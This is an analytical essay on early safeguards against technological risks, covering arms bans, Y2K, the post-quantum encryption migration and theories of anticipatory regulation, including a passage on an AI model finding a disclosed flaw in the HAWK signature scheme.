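Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding laser weapons in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts to work out what the weapons would do. In January 1995 the United States still opposed a ban. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". That October, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban with American support.

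The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, and it protects people whether or not they wear glasses. Governments may not transfer such weapons to anyone, and they must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

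The Protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, disable cameras and dazzle people temporarily. It does not cover blindness caused as a side effect of a legitimate use. It also does not ban making or keeping blinding laser weapons, and it has no inspectors.

These exceptions largely explain why the United States changed its mind. The Pentagon could keep the lasers it relied on and give up only a weapon that added little to what a rifle could do. It also had reason to fear that a cheap device for blinding pilots would attract terrorists and weaker armies. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners publicised the American programmes, and members of Congress and veterans' groups objected to them. Many people also found deliberate blinding especially cruel because a destroyed retina, unlike most battlefield wounds, does not heal even partly.

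The ban took effect in July 1998, and 109 countries had joined by April 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. No army is known to have used a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since. But in 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two of its airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a laser. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, and a designer's intent is difficult to prove. Armies are also starting to use much more powerful lasers against drones, and these could blind bystanders without violating the ban.

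The ban on blinding lasers came before the first serious harm and has held for almost three decades, but it is hard to say how much harm it prevented, because armies might have lost interest in these weapons anyway. The best evidence that the ban mattered is that the United States cancelled a portable laser that could damage eyes, and was close to production, in the same month as the Vienna agreement.

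### The gas declaration of 1899

An earlier ban on an untried weapon failed badly. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, European governments agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such a shell in service. The American delegate, the naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to agree, arguing that nobody had tested gas shells properly and that delegates would therefore be voting without knowing the facts. He also doubted that gas was any crueller than sinking a ship at night and drowning its crew. The United States never joined, but Germany and France did, and Britain followed in 1907.

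The declaration was easy to evade because it covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gas. In October 1914 German guns fired shells that contained both an irritant and shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Because the cylinders were not projectiles, German officials could claim that they had kept to the declaration, although a separate rule of 1907 banned poison in general.

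Britain and France soon used gas too, and both sides were firing shells whose only military purpose was to spread it, which the 1899 declaration plainly forbade. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people in the war and injured more than a million. The declaration was a safeguard adopted before the harm, and it failed. The Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war more broadly, followed in 1925 as a response to the harm.

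Better drafting might have delayed the use of gas but probably would not have stopped it. By 1915 the armies on the Western Front were stuck, and their commanders were looking for anything that might break through. Once Germany had used gas, its enemies saw no reason to hold back. The laser ban has not yet been tested in a world war, but it avoids one of the old drafting mistakes. It covers weapons that blind people as "one of their combat functions", not only those whose sole purpose is to blind.

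The Second World War suggests that fear of retaliation can prevent the use of poison gas more effectively than a promise not to use it. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Japan did use gas in China, which had little ability to retaliate with gas.

### Banning what nobody yet depends on

Governments can give something up more easily before anyone has built an industry or a war plan around it. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets the original members inspect one another's stations at any time. No country had important forces there to withdraw. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Nobody had put a nuclear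 weapon into orbit, but an American nuclear test in space in 1962 had damaged several satellites, so the negotiators had some experience of the danger. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to send a warhead part of the way round the Earth, which did not technically break the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. Both treaties have mostly held, but the Antarctic one has been easier to keep because countries would gain little by breaking it and inspectors can visit.

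### Whether bans work only on things of little use

Governments in all these cases may simply have given up things they did not much want, and a good deal of evidence supports this view. The EPA banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators. The laser ban did not cover any laser that armies relied on, and no government needed a naval base in Antarctica. Governments have also gone back on bans when a weapon started to look useful. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the 1997 treaty against landmines because they feared a Russian attack.

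But the objection doesn't fit every case. The world eventually gave up CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and factories as well as in spray cans, even though they were extremely useful. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed even though the shells had no proven use at the time. Leaded petrol had a workable alternative and still lasted for generations. A product that society can replace can still be very valuable to the company that sells it, and in 1925 the company selling leaded petrol had more influence than the people who would breathe the exhaust.

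People also tend to judge how useful a product or weapon was after seeing what happened to it. In January 1995 the American delegation still thought a ban on blinding lasers would cause more trouble than it was worth. If the United States had kept its laser programme, armies might by now have trained with the weapons, bought protection against them and come to regard them as normal.

I think the sceptic is right about the narrower point that none of these cases shows governments imposing and keeping an early ban on something they believed they could not manage without. With CFCs, governments avoided this problem by making exceptions. The Montreal Protocol let asthma inhalers and some military fire extinguishers keep using the banned chemicals while manufacturers looked for replacements. By 2001, when Farman wrote, manufacturers had largely replaced the CFCs in inhalers.

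## Preparing for a known technical deadline

People know far more in advance about some technical faults than governments knew about CFCs and blinding lasers, which they restricted based on forecasts that might have been wrong. Programmers knew to the second when two-digit years would stop working. Cryptographers have known since 1994 how a large quantum computer would break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, though not when anyone will build one.

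### The year 2000 fault

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. They expected owners to replace these programs long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but many owners kept them.

Suppose a pension system stores a pensioner's birth year, 1930, as 30. In 1999 it correctly calculates the pensioner's age as 99 − 30 = 69. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 30 = −30. It might then crash, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and stop paying the pension because the pensioner seems to be 30. This fault became known as Y2K.

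The programmer Robert Bemer warned about the year 2000 problem in print in 1971, but most organisations did not start repairs until about 1995. By then, programs that handled future dates had begun to fail. Some shops' card machines, for example, could not process credit cards that expired in 2000. These small failures gave people feedback years before the deadline.

Organisations first had to find out which systems they owned, because many had no accurate list. The US Defense Department didn't know how many of its systems were critical. Programmers then searched the code for dates and repaired them in one of two main ways. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing the stored data too, or use "windowing", which kept two digits and added a rule for guessing the century. With a pivot of 50, for example, a program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50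 to 99 as 1950 to 1999.

Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem until the pivot year. It could also cause errors when systems with different pivot years exchanged data. A program with a pivot of 30 reads the year 40 as 1940, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2040.

Engineers could test a Y2K repair by setting a computer's clock forward. This made Y2K much easier to prepare for than a reactor meltdown, because they could simulate the disaster as often as they liked without causing it. The tests caught real faults. Emergency telephone systems in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during a test three days before the deadline.

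Nobody knows exactly how much this cost. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, including more than $8 billion in federal spending. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Some of the money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway.

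### What still went wrong

Hundreds of systems failed, most of them briefly. A ground station for American spy satellites stopped working properly. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Some repairs caused new problems. A telephone company in Milwaukee had to reprint part of its directory after new Y2K-ready software filled it with errors.

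The committee published its list in February 2000, too early to include one of the worst cases. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until that May, and more than 150 of them were given the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Four women wrongly classed as low risk had babies with the condition.

The repairs did not prevent all harm. But the risk that had justified spending hundreds of billions of dollars was that power, banking and transport would fail at the same time, and that did not happen anywhere.

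### Was the money wasted?

Sceptics point to Italy, Spain and Russia, which did much less than the United States and spent less per person, yet had no disaster. The committee admitted it was surprised by how little went wrong abroad.

One reply is that these countries benefited from other people's work. Much of the world ran the same commercial software, so when a supplier fixed a program for its American customers, it could send the fix to everyone else. Countries that started late could also use diagnostic tools and instructions that others had already paid to develop. Multinational companies fixed the systems in their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to fix theirs.

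Countries also did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, although many only set their computers' clocks back. The calendar for 2000 matches the one for 1972, so a machine that needed only the right day of the week could run on the 1972 date for a while. Other organisations switched to manual operation over the new year, which was easier in places that relied less on computers.

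The last reply is that many failures stayed secret. Britain, Germany and 30 other countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, even though reliable news services had found many in those countries. Deseret News quoted the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, as saying that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed". Embarrassment could explain why wrong bills and broken cash registers went unreported, but it can't explain the lack of reported blackouts, because no country could have hidden one.

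Firms that skipped the repairs provide a better test than countries do. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its accounting program could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that lacked the supplier's upgrade. The fault therefore did damage where people ignored it. But these failures were small, and the owners could fix them afterwards. They cannot show what would have happened if banks, power companies and their suppliers had all failed in the same week, with too few programmers to fix them all.

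The Y2K alarm about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, was mostly false. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. Tests late in 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Much of the fear about power stations and factories was based on the earlier figure.

The committee concluded that the spending was necessary, but it had been urging that spending for nearly two years. AI Impacts, which gave the effort a middling 5.76 in its survey of foresight, thought the problem was easy to solve even for people who started late. Both views can be right, because late starters could use tools that early starters had written. Still, a country that waited for others to write those tools was taking a risk. The repairs to business software seem to have been worth the money, but much of the work on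 embedded chips probably was not.

### How a quantum computer would break encryption

When two computers connect over the internet, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key without having shared one beforehand. They also use it for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely slow.

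In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to find the prime factors of a large number. To factor a number N, the computer starts with another number a and finds the smallest positive power r for which aʳ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. If N is 15 and a is 7, the first four powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, so r is 4. Half of r is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5.

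Anyone who can factor the large number in an RSA public key can break the encryption. These numbers have hundreds of digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor them in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. A version of the same algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. No publicly known quantum computer is yet large enough to attack the keys people use.

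### Why waiting for the machine is too late

An eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, so new encryption cannot protect copies already taken. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) notes that foreign actors may already be collecting data for this purpose.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the timing problem as an inequality. An organisation is too late if:

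x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z is how many years remain until the machine exists. The organisation keeps sending vulnerable data until year y, and the last of it must stay secret until year x + y, so if z is less than x + y, someone can read data that should still be secret.

Suppose a machine that can break current encryption is 10 years away and migrating to new encryption takes six. A shop whose payment details matter for three years needs 3 + 6 = 9 years, so it is safe with a year to spare. A hospital that must protect records for 30 years needs 30 + 6 = 36 years, so the last records it sends under the old encryption could be readable 26 years too early. Even if the hospital changed its encryption today, records it sent yesterday would be exposed in 10 years. Migrating faster would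 still help, because each year saved means one year less of exposed records.

Unlike encrypted data, digital signatures are not put at risk by recordings made before a working quantum computer exists. Forging a signature requires the computer itself, so an organisation only has to finish switching to new signatures before one arrives. But the switch can take a very long time, because some satellites and industrial machines check software updates with keys that nobody can easily replace.

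The inequality's weakness is that nobody knows z. It also assumes that someone recorded the data. It still shows that a safeguard can come in time for some data and too late for other data on the same network.

### Thirty years to a standard

A replacement was slow to follow Shor's discovery. Cryptographers held the first conference on the problem in 2006. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, announced plans to change its encryption. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, invited researchers anywhere to propose new methods. It received 82 proposals and published the 69 it accepted as complete so that others could try to break them.

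Researchers broke many of the schemes submitted to NIST as candidates for quantum-resistant standards. In 2022 a researcher showed that an attacker could recover a key for Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year others broke SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, in about an hour. In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The first two rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics, so a discovery about lattices should not break all three.

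NIST had also asked for more signature schemes in 2022. One of them, HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review, and in May 2026 NIST chose it as one of nine candidates for the third round. In July the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert on lattices.

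HAWK hides a very regular lattice by transforming it. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this could be done until the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to get the promised security, and HAWK's main attraction had been its small size.

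Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results that same week. So people would probably have found the flaw soon without AI. Nobody was relying on HAWK, so withdrawing it put no one's data at risk. The safeguard failed in a test designed to find bad safeguards, which is a much better outcome than that of the fallout forecast at Bikini.

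### The migration in late 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to the new quantum-resistant encryption standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the earlier federal deadline was 2035.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment bought for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |
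| 2029 | Google and the internet company Cloudflare aim to finish their own migrations |
| 31 December 2030 | Federal agencies' most important systems must use the new methods to agree on keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same systems must use the new methods for signatures |

*NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, meaning that it will discourage their use. Other governments have their own timetables. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

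Web traffic has moved quickly to post-quantum encryption. In the third quarter of 2026, 57 percent of requests passing through Cloudflare's network used it, up from 32 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). This was the easy part, because a few companies make most browsers and can update them automatically. The figures also cover only how computers agree on encryption keys. A study by the research organisation MITRE, described in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), found that digital signatures are further behind.

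At the start of December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. Quantum computers were no longer the only threat. Officials have not said which systems are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the most common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covered both RSA and elliptic curves. American agencies said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including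 Apple, Google and OpenAI, backed the call to move faster.

If ordinary computers can break today's encryption with a method found by AI, then z in Mosca's inequality might be much smaller than quantum hardware researchers would estimate. That same week, Anthropic published work that weakens the mathematics behind the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company found no practical way to break them, but Otto quotes it as "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

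Engineers have two protections against choosing a weak encryption method. Many web connections now combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA also wants organisations to be able to replace one method with another quickly, an ability called crypto-agility. This applies David Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to reverse, and it is useful whether the next unexpected threat comes from a quantum computer or an AI model.

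### What a date does for budgets and responsibility

Large software projects usually run late, but the year 2000 (Y2K) deadline could not be moved. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. In early 1999, many company boards still thought of Y2K as a technical matter that did not need their attention. The Senate committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, and believed that moving responsibility from technicians to top managers was crucial. Financial regulators punished brokers who failed to report on their readiness, and a 1998 law limited the liability of companies that shared information about the fault in good faith.

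A distant date prompted much less action. Bemer's warning came 29 years before the deadline, and for most of that time managers could leave the problem to their successors.

Quantum computing has no fixed date, but Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA. DuPont could demand evidence that CFCs were harmful before it stopped making them, but a bank can't reasonably demand similar evidence before it replaces RSA. It can still argue that nobody will build such a computer for decades, and put off the replacement for another year.

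An official deadline makes the migration to post-quantum cryptography harder to postpone. The June order gave each agency 30 days to name a person in charge of its migration and gave the White House budget office 90 days to issue guidance on migration plans, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. Under the rule for new national security equipment, agencies replace much of their old encryption as equipment wears out, which spreads the cost over ordinary purchases.

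But a government can move a deadline it set itself, and missing that deadline may have no visible result. An organisation that had not fixed the dates in its software by 1 January 2000 could find out from a wrong bill within days. An agency that misses the 2030 deadline will probably notice nothing unusual the next day, even if someone is recording its traffic.

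## Conditions that separate success from failure

The number of people who must cooperate can't fully explain why some early safeguards work and others fail. A huge number of organisations had to repair their software before 2000, and most of them did it in time. In 1939, two groups of physicists failed to keep a measurement secret, though no one else had to cooperate.

The two fullest accounts come from Morone and Woodhouse and from Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Both use a looser test of success than whether the safeguard came first. Morone and Woodhouse count a technology as a success if it has caused no catastrophe. Parson also counts harms that governments brought under control late, such as air pollution from cars. Their explanations still apply to early safeguards, because acting early also requires knowing about the danger and being able to do something about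 it.

### Five strategies against catastrophe

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. They found that regulators used five strategies, but rarely all five on one technology.

The most basic condition for success is protecting against the worst outcome. Regulators can ban a technology, limit how much people use it, stop a mistake from turning into an accident, contain the accident, or reduce the damage afterwards. For example, they can hand out iodine pills after a reactor accident to protect people's thyroids. Bans usually mean giving up too much, and reducing the damage afterwards does too little, so regulators mostly rely on the steps in between.

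Regulators also err on the side of caution when they don't know how bad a danger is. Much then depends on who has to prove that a product is safe or harmful. American law once banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however weakly. Chemists became so good at detecting traces of suspect chemicals that they found some in almost every food, and officials rarely applied the rule.

Testing can show whether a precaution is necessary. In the early 1950s engineers worried that boiling water would make a reactor unstable, so they tested this by letting it boil in small experimental reactors. The reactors stayed under control, and the industry later built power stations that worked this way. Testing is much less informative for a full meltdown, because one could happen in many different ways and a deliberate meltdown would show engineers only one of them.

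Regulators have to set priorities when there are too many possible dangers to test. In the 1980s, more than 60,000 chemicals were in use in the United States, and researchers had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them for whether they caused cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency looked first at chemicals that companies made in large amounts, that resembled known carcinogens, or that many people came into contact with.

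The last strategy is to learn from error. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators did this worst, because they usually waited for mistakes to show up instead of arranging in advance to notice them.

Together, the strategies form a cycle in which regulators start with strict precautions, learn from tests and experience how dangerous the technology is, and then tighten or loosen the rules. The recombinant DNA guidelines came closest to this. Reactor regulators began in much the same way, but their rules kept getting stricter while the DNA rules got looser. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the hazards, since scientists could contain and test bacteria far more easily than large reactors.

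Ordinary trial and error is enough only when people can bear the mistakes and find out about them fairly soon. Morone and Woodhouse recommend creating those conditions where they don't exist. If a mistake would be severe, regulators should put protections in place before experimenting. If results take too long to arrive, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

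### Knowledge and control

According to the Collingridge dilemma, people can control a technology only before they understand its harms. Parson agrees that control often weakens as knowledge grows, but argues that the problem is much worse for some risks than for others, and that strong control can make up for weak knowledge.

Parson names three kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed fairly well:

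- New technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine still gives off pollutants that chemists understand.
- Complex systems with precautions built in, such as reactors and airliners. Serious accidents are too rare to teach people much, but a small number of competent operators run the equipment, and hardly anyone opposes safety.
- Scientific research that might go catastrophically wrong, such as the early gene-splicing experiments. Knowledge is weakest here, but funders can withhold money and the researchers mostly know one another.

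The three kinds managed badly are harder to control, harder to understand, or both:

- Newly discovered ways of doing harm, such as the effect of CFCs on ozone. By the time of the discovery the product is in wide use, and its makers can mix honest scientific doubt with self-interest.
- Risks that depend mainly on how people behave, such as the effect of smartphones on driving.
- Loosely defined fields that share one name, such as nanotechnology. A rule aimed at the name may cover harmless work and miss the dangerous part.

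Parson's verdict on nuclear power is open to challenge. It rests mostly on how few people radiation has killed, and Parson puts deaths from the Fukushima evacuation at roughly fifty, while Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. But the categories don't depend on that verdict, and they explain fairly well why biologists could agree on a moratorium within months while governments took over a decade to agree on large cuts in CFCs.

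### Six conditions

The two accounts and the earlier cases suggest six conditions that help an early safeguard succeed. The first two are about knowledge and the rest are about control.

- **A known mechanism:** people understand how the technology would do harm.
- **Safe tests:** they can study the danger on a small scale without causing it.
- **Few actors:** only a few groups have to cooperate.
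- **An affordable alternative:** there is a substitute or a fix at a bearable price.
- **Little dependence:** few people or plans rely on the technology yet.
- **Authority to stop:** somebody has the power to halt the activity.

The table scores the main cases on what people knew and could do at the date shown. People count as having authority even if they did not use it. The scores are rough judgements, and a historian of any one case could reasonably change some of them.

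| Case | Mechanism | Tests | Few actors | Alternative | Little dependence | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ban failed in 1915 |
| French boilers, 1823 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Early rules, little lasting benefit |
| American steamboats, 1824–38 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Rules followed hundreds of deaths |
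| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Missed warning |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Failed, then worked in 1940 |
| Igniting the air, 1945 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | False alarm |
| Castle Bravo fallout, 1954 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Forecast failed |
| American power reactors, 1950s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Containment held in 1979 |
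| Thalidomide in the United States, 1960 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most harm prevented |
| Nuclear weapon locks, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No unauthorised use, effect unproven |
| Lunar quarantine, 1969 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | False alarm, and the barrier leaked |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Pause held, danger mostly absent |
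| CFC spray cans, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Early ban, modest benefit |
| Chernobyl's control rods, 1983 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Missed warning |
| Other CFC uses, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Most harm to people prevented |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ban has held |
| Year 2000 fault, 1995–99 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly worked |
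| Colliders, 1999 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No sign of danger |
| Fukushima's tsunami defences, 2008 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Missed warning |
| Edited babies, 2015 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Restraint failed in 2018 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Too early to tell |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Too early to tell |

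Most of these cases are well documented because something went very well or very badly, so they are not a random sample. The table can therefore show patterns, but not how often early safeguards succeed. It is also a weak test of the six conditions, because the conditions came partly from the same cases. Six conditions with three possible scores each allow 729 different rows, so with only 22 cases it would be easy to find a meaningless pattern.

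With that warning, authority looks like the most important condition. Nobody could stop the activity in six of the cases, and five of those went badly. Comparing leaded petrol with CFC spray cans also suggests that authority matters. Society depended less on leaded petrol in 1925 than on spray cans in 1978, so leaded petrol should have been easier to restrict, but an agency had the power to act only on spray cans.

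### Cases that do not fit

The bans on gas shells and blinding lasers score the same on the six conditions, but the gas-shell ban failed and the laser ban has held so far, perhaps mainly because there has been no world war since it was adopted. None of the six conditions covers how badly somebody will want to break the rule later.

Chernobyl, Fukushima and Castle Bravo show that having the authority to prevent harm isn't enough. In all three, people who could have prevented the harm were also running the operation and had reasons to carry on. An independent regulator might have done better. Independence probably helps but isn't essential, since the Atomic Energy Commission was promoting nuclear power while it wrote the American reactor rules that protected the public at Three Mile Island in 1979.

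The year 2000 repairs succeeded even though almost every organisation had to act and everyone depended on computers. But nobody had to give anything up, and an organisation that skipped the work risked breaking its own systems. Having few actors seems to matter mainly when each group could gain by refusing to cooperate, as Joliot's team could in 1939 by publishing first.

Thalidomide is the one success in which the danger was not understood beforehand. The case suggests that requiring sellers to prove that a drug is safe, as the 1938 drug law did, can partly make up for not understanding the danger.

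Cases whose outcome was still unknown are a fairer test of these ideas. In a book first published in 1986, Morone and Woodhouse called international action on ozone and on global warming "improbable", because no country could solve either problem alone and countries had different reasons to act. They were wrong about ozone, as governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year. Their forecast about warming has mostly held. Governments have signed climate treaties, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1986.

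Ozone depletion and climate change were treated as more alike than they were. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell the replacements, while nearly everyone burns fossil fuels or depends on somebody who does. The number of actors, the available alternatives and the degree of dependence explain the different results better than the need for international agreement, which both problems shared.

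### Luck and imaginary dangers

The successes could be mostly luck, and Parson partly accepts this for the research cases. The reviews of gene splicing and colliders may have been careful risk management, or closer to a ritual before an "existential gamble" that happened to turn out well.

When accidents are rare, a safe record is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit was five in 10 million a year. For 200 people living within a mile of a reactor, the limit would allow an average of one death every 10,000 years.

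Suppose that the country had 100 reactors, each ten times as dangerous as the goal allowed, and that each fatal accident killed one person. Such an accident would happen once every ten years on average, but the chance of having none in any ten years would be about 37 percent. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that regulators had met their goal. Morone and Woodhouse thought it would take hundreds of years of experience to be sure.

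The other possibility is that there was nothing to prevent. Eleven of the 22 cases look like successes because people took precautions and little or no harm followed. In four of those, the danger was absent or mostly absent: the burning atmosphere, the colliders, the Moon germs and the bacteria that worried Paul Berg's committee. Two more, the weapon locks and the laser ban, addressed real dangers, but nobody can show that they prevented any harm.

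The remaining five rows cover four technologies, and other evidence supports each row. The containment at Three Mile Island held back the products of a real meltdown. Thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects in countries that allowed it. Scientists have measured what chlorine does to ozone. Businesses that skipped their year 2000 upgrades had the failures programmers had predicted. So luck and false alarms can explain much of the apparent record, but not all of it.

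In these five rows, tests, alternatives and authority never score "No", while the other three conditions each do at least once. Five rows are far too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that widespread dependence on a technology is less of an obstacle to an early safeguard than having no one able to act.

### The cost of acting early

The best-known critic of early safeguards was the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Trial Without Error*, published four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and he argued, surely correctly, that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

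In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky defines anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, such as by refusing to let a company sell a drug. He defines resilience as coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, such as by having an industry that can invent drugs for new diseases.

Wildavsky's main argument was that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen, and guarding against all of them uses up money and skill that they will need for the disaster nobody imagined. Expensive precautions also drive out small organisations. The large ones that remain tend to respond to trouble in the same way, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Wildavsky preferred variety, such as a country that gets its energy from several sources and can switch if one fails.

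Caution about one danger can also increase another. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 Americans in 2010. If some safety rules made reactors more expensive without making them much safer, and companies burned coal instead, then the rules contributed to some of those deaths. Nobody in the 1970s would have counted such deaths against the rules, because deaths from air pollution can't be traced to a single time and place, as deaths from a reactor accident can.

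Wildavsky accepted the need for anticipation in some cases. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if a small error could bring catastrophe, people would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". In his later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky favours anticipation in that book only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it.

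Short objected that even if trial and error makes society safer on average, the people hurt by the errors are often not the ones who benefit. Short also argued that the approach assumes companies will look for their mistakes and correct them, when they often have a short-term interest in not doing so, as the makers of leaded petrol did. Short added that some damage may become impossible to repair.

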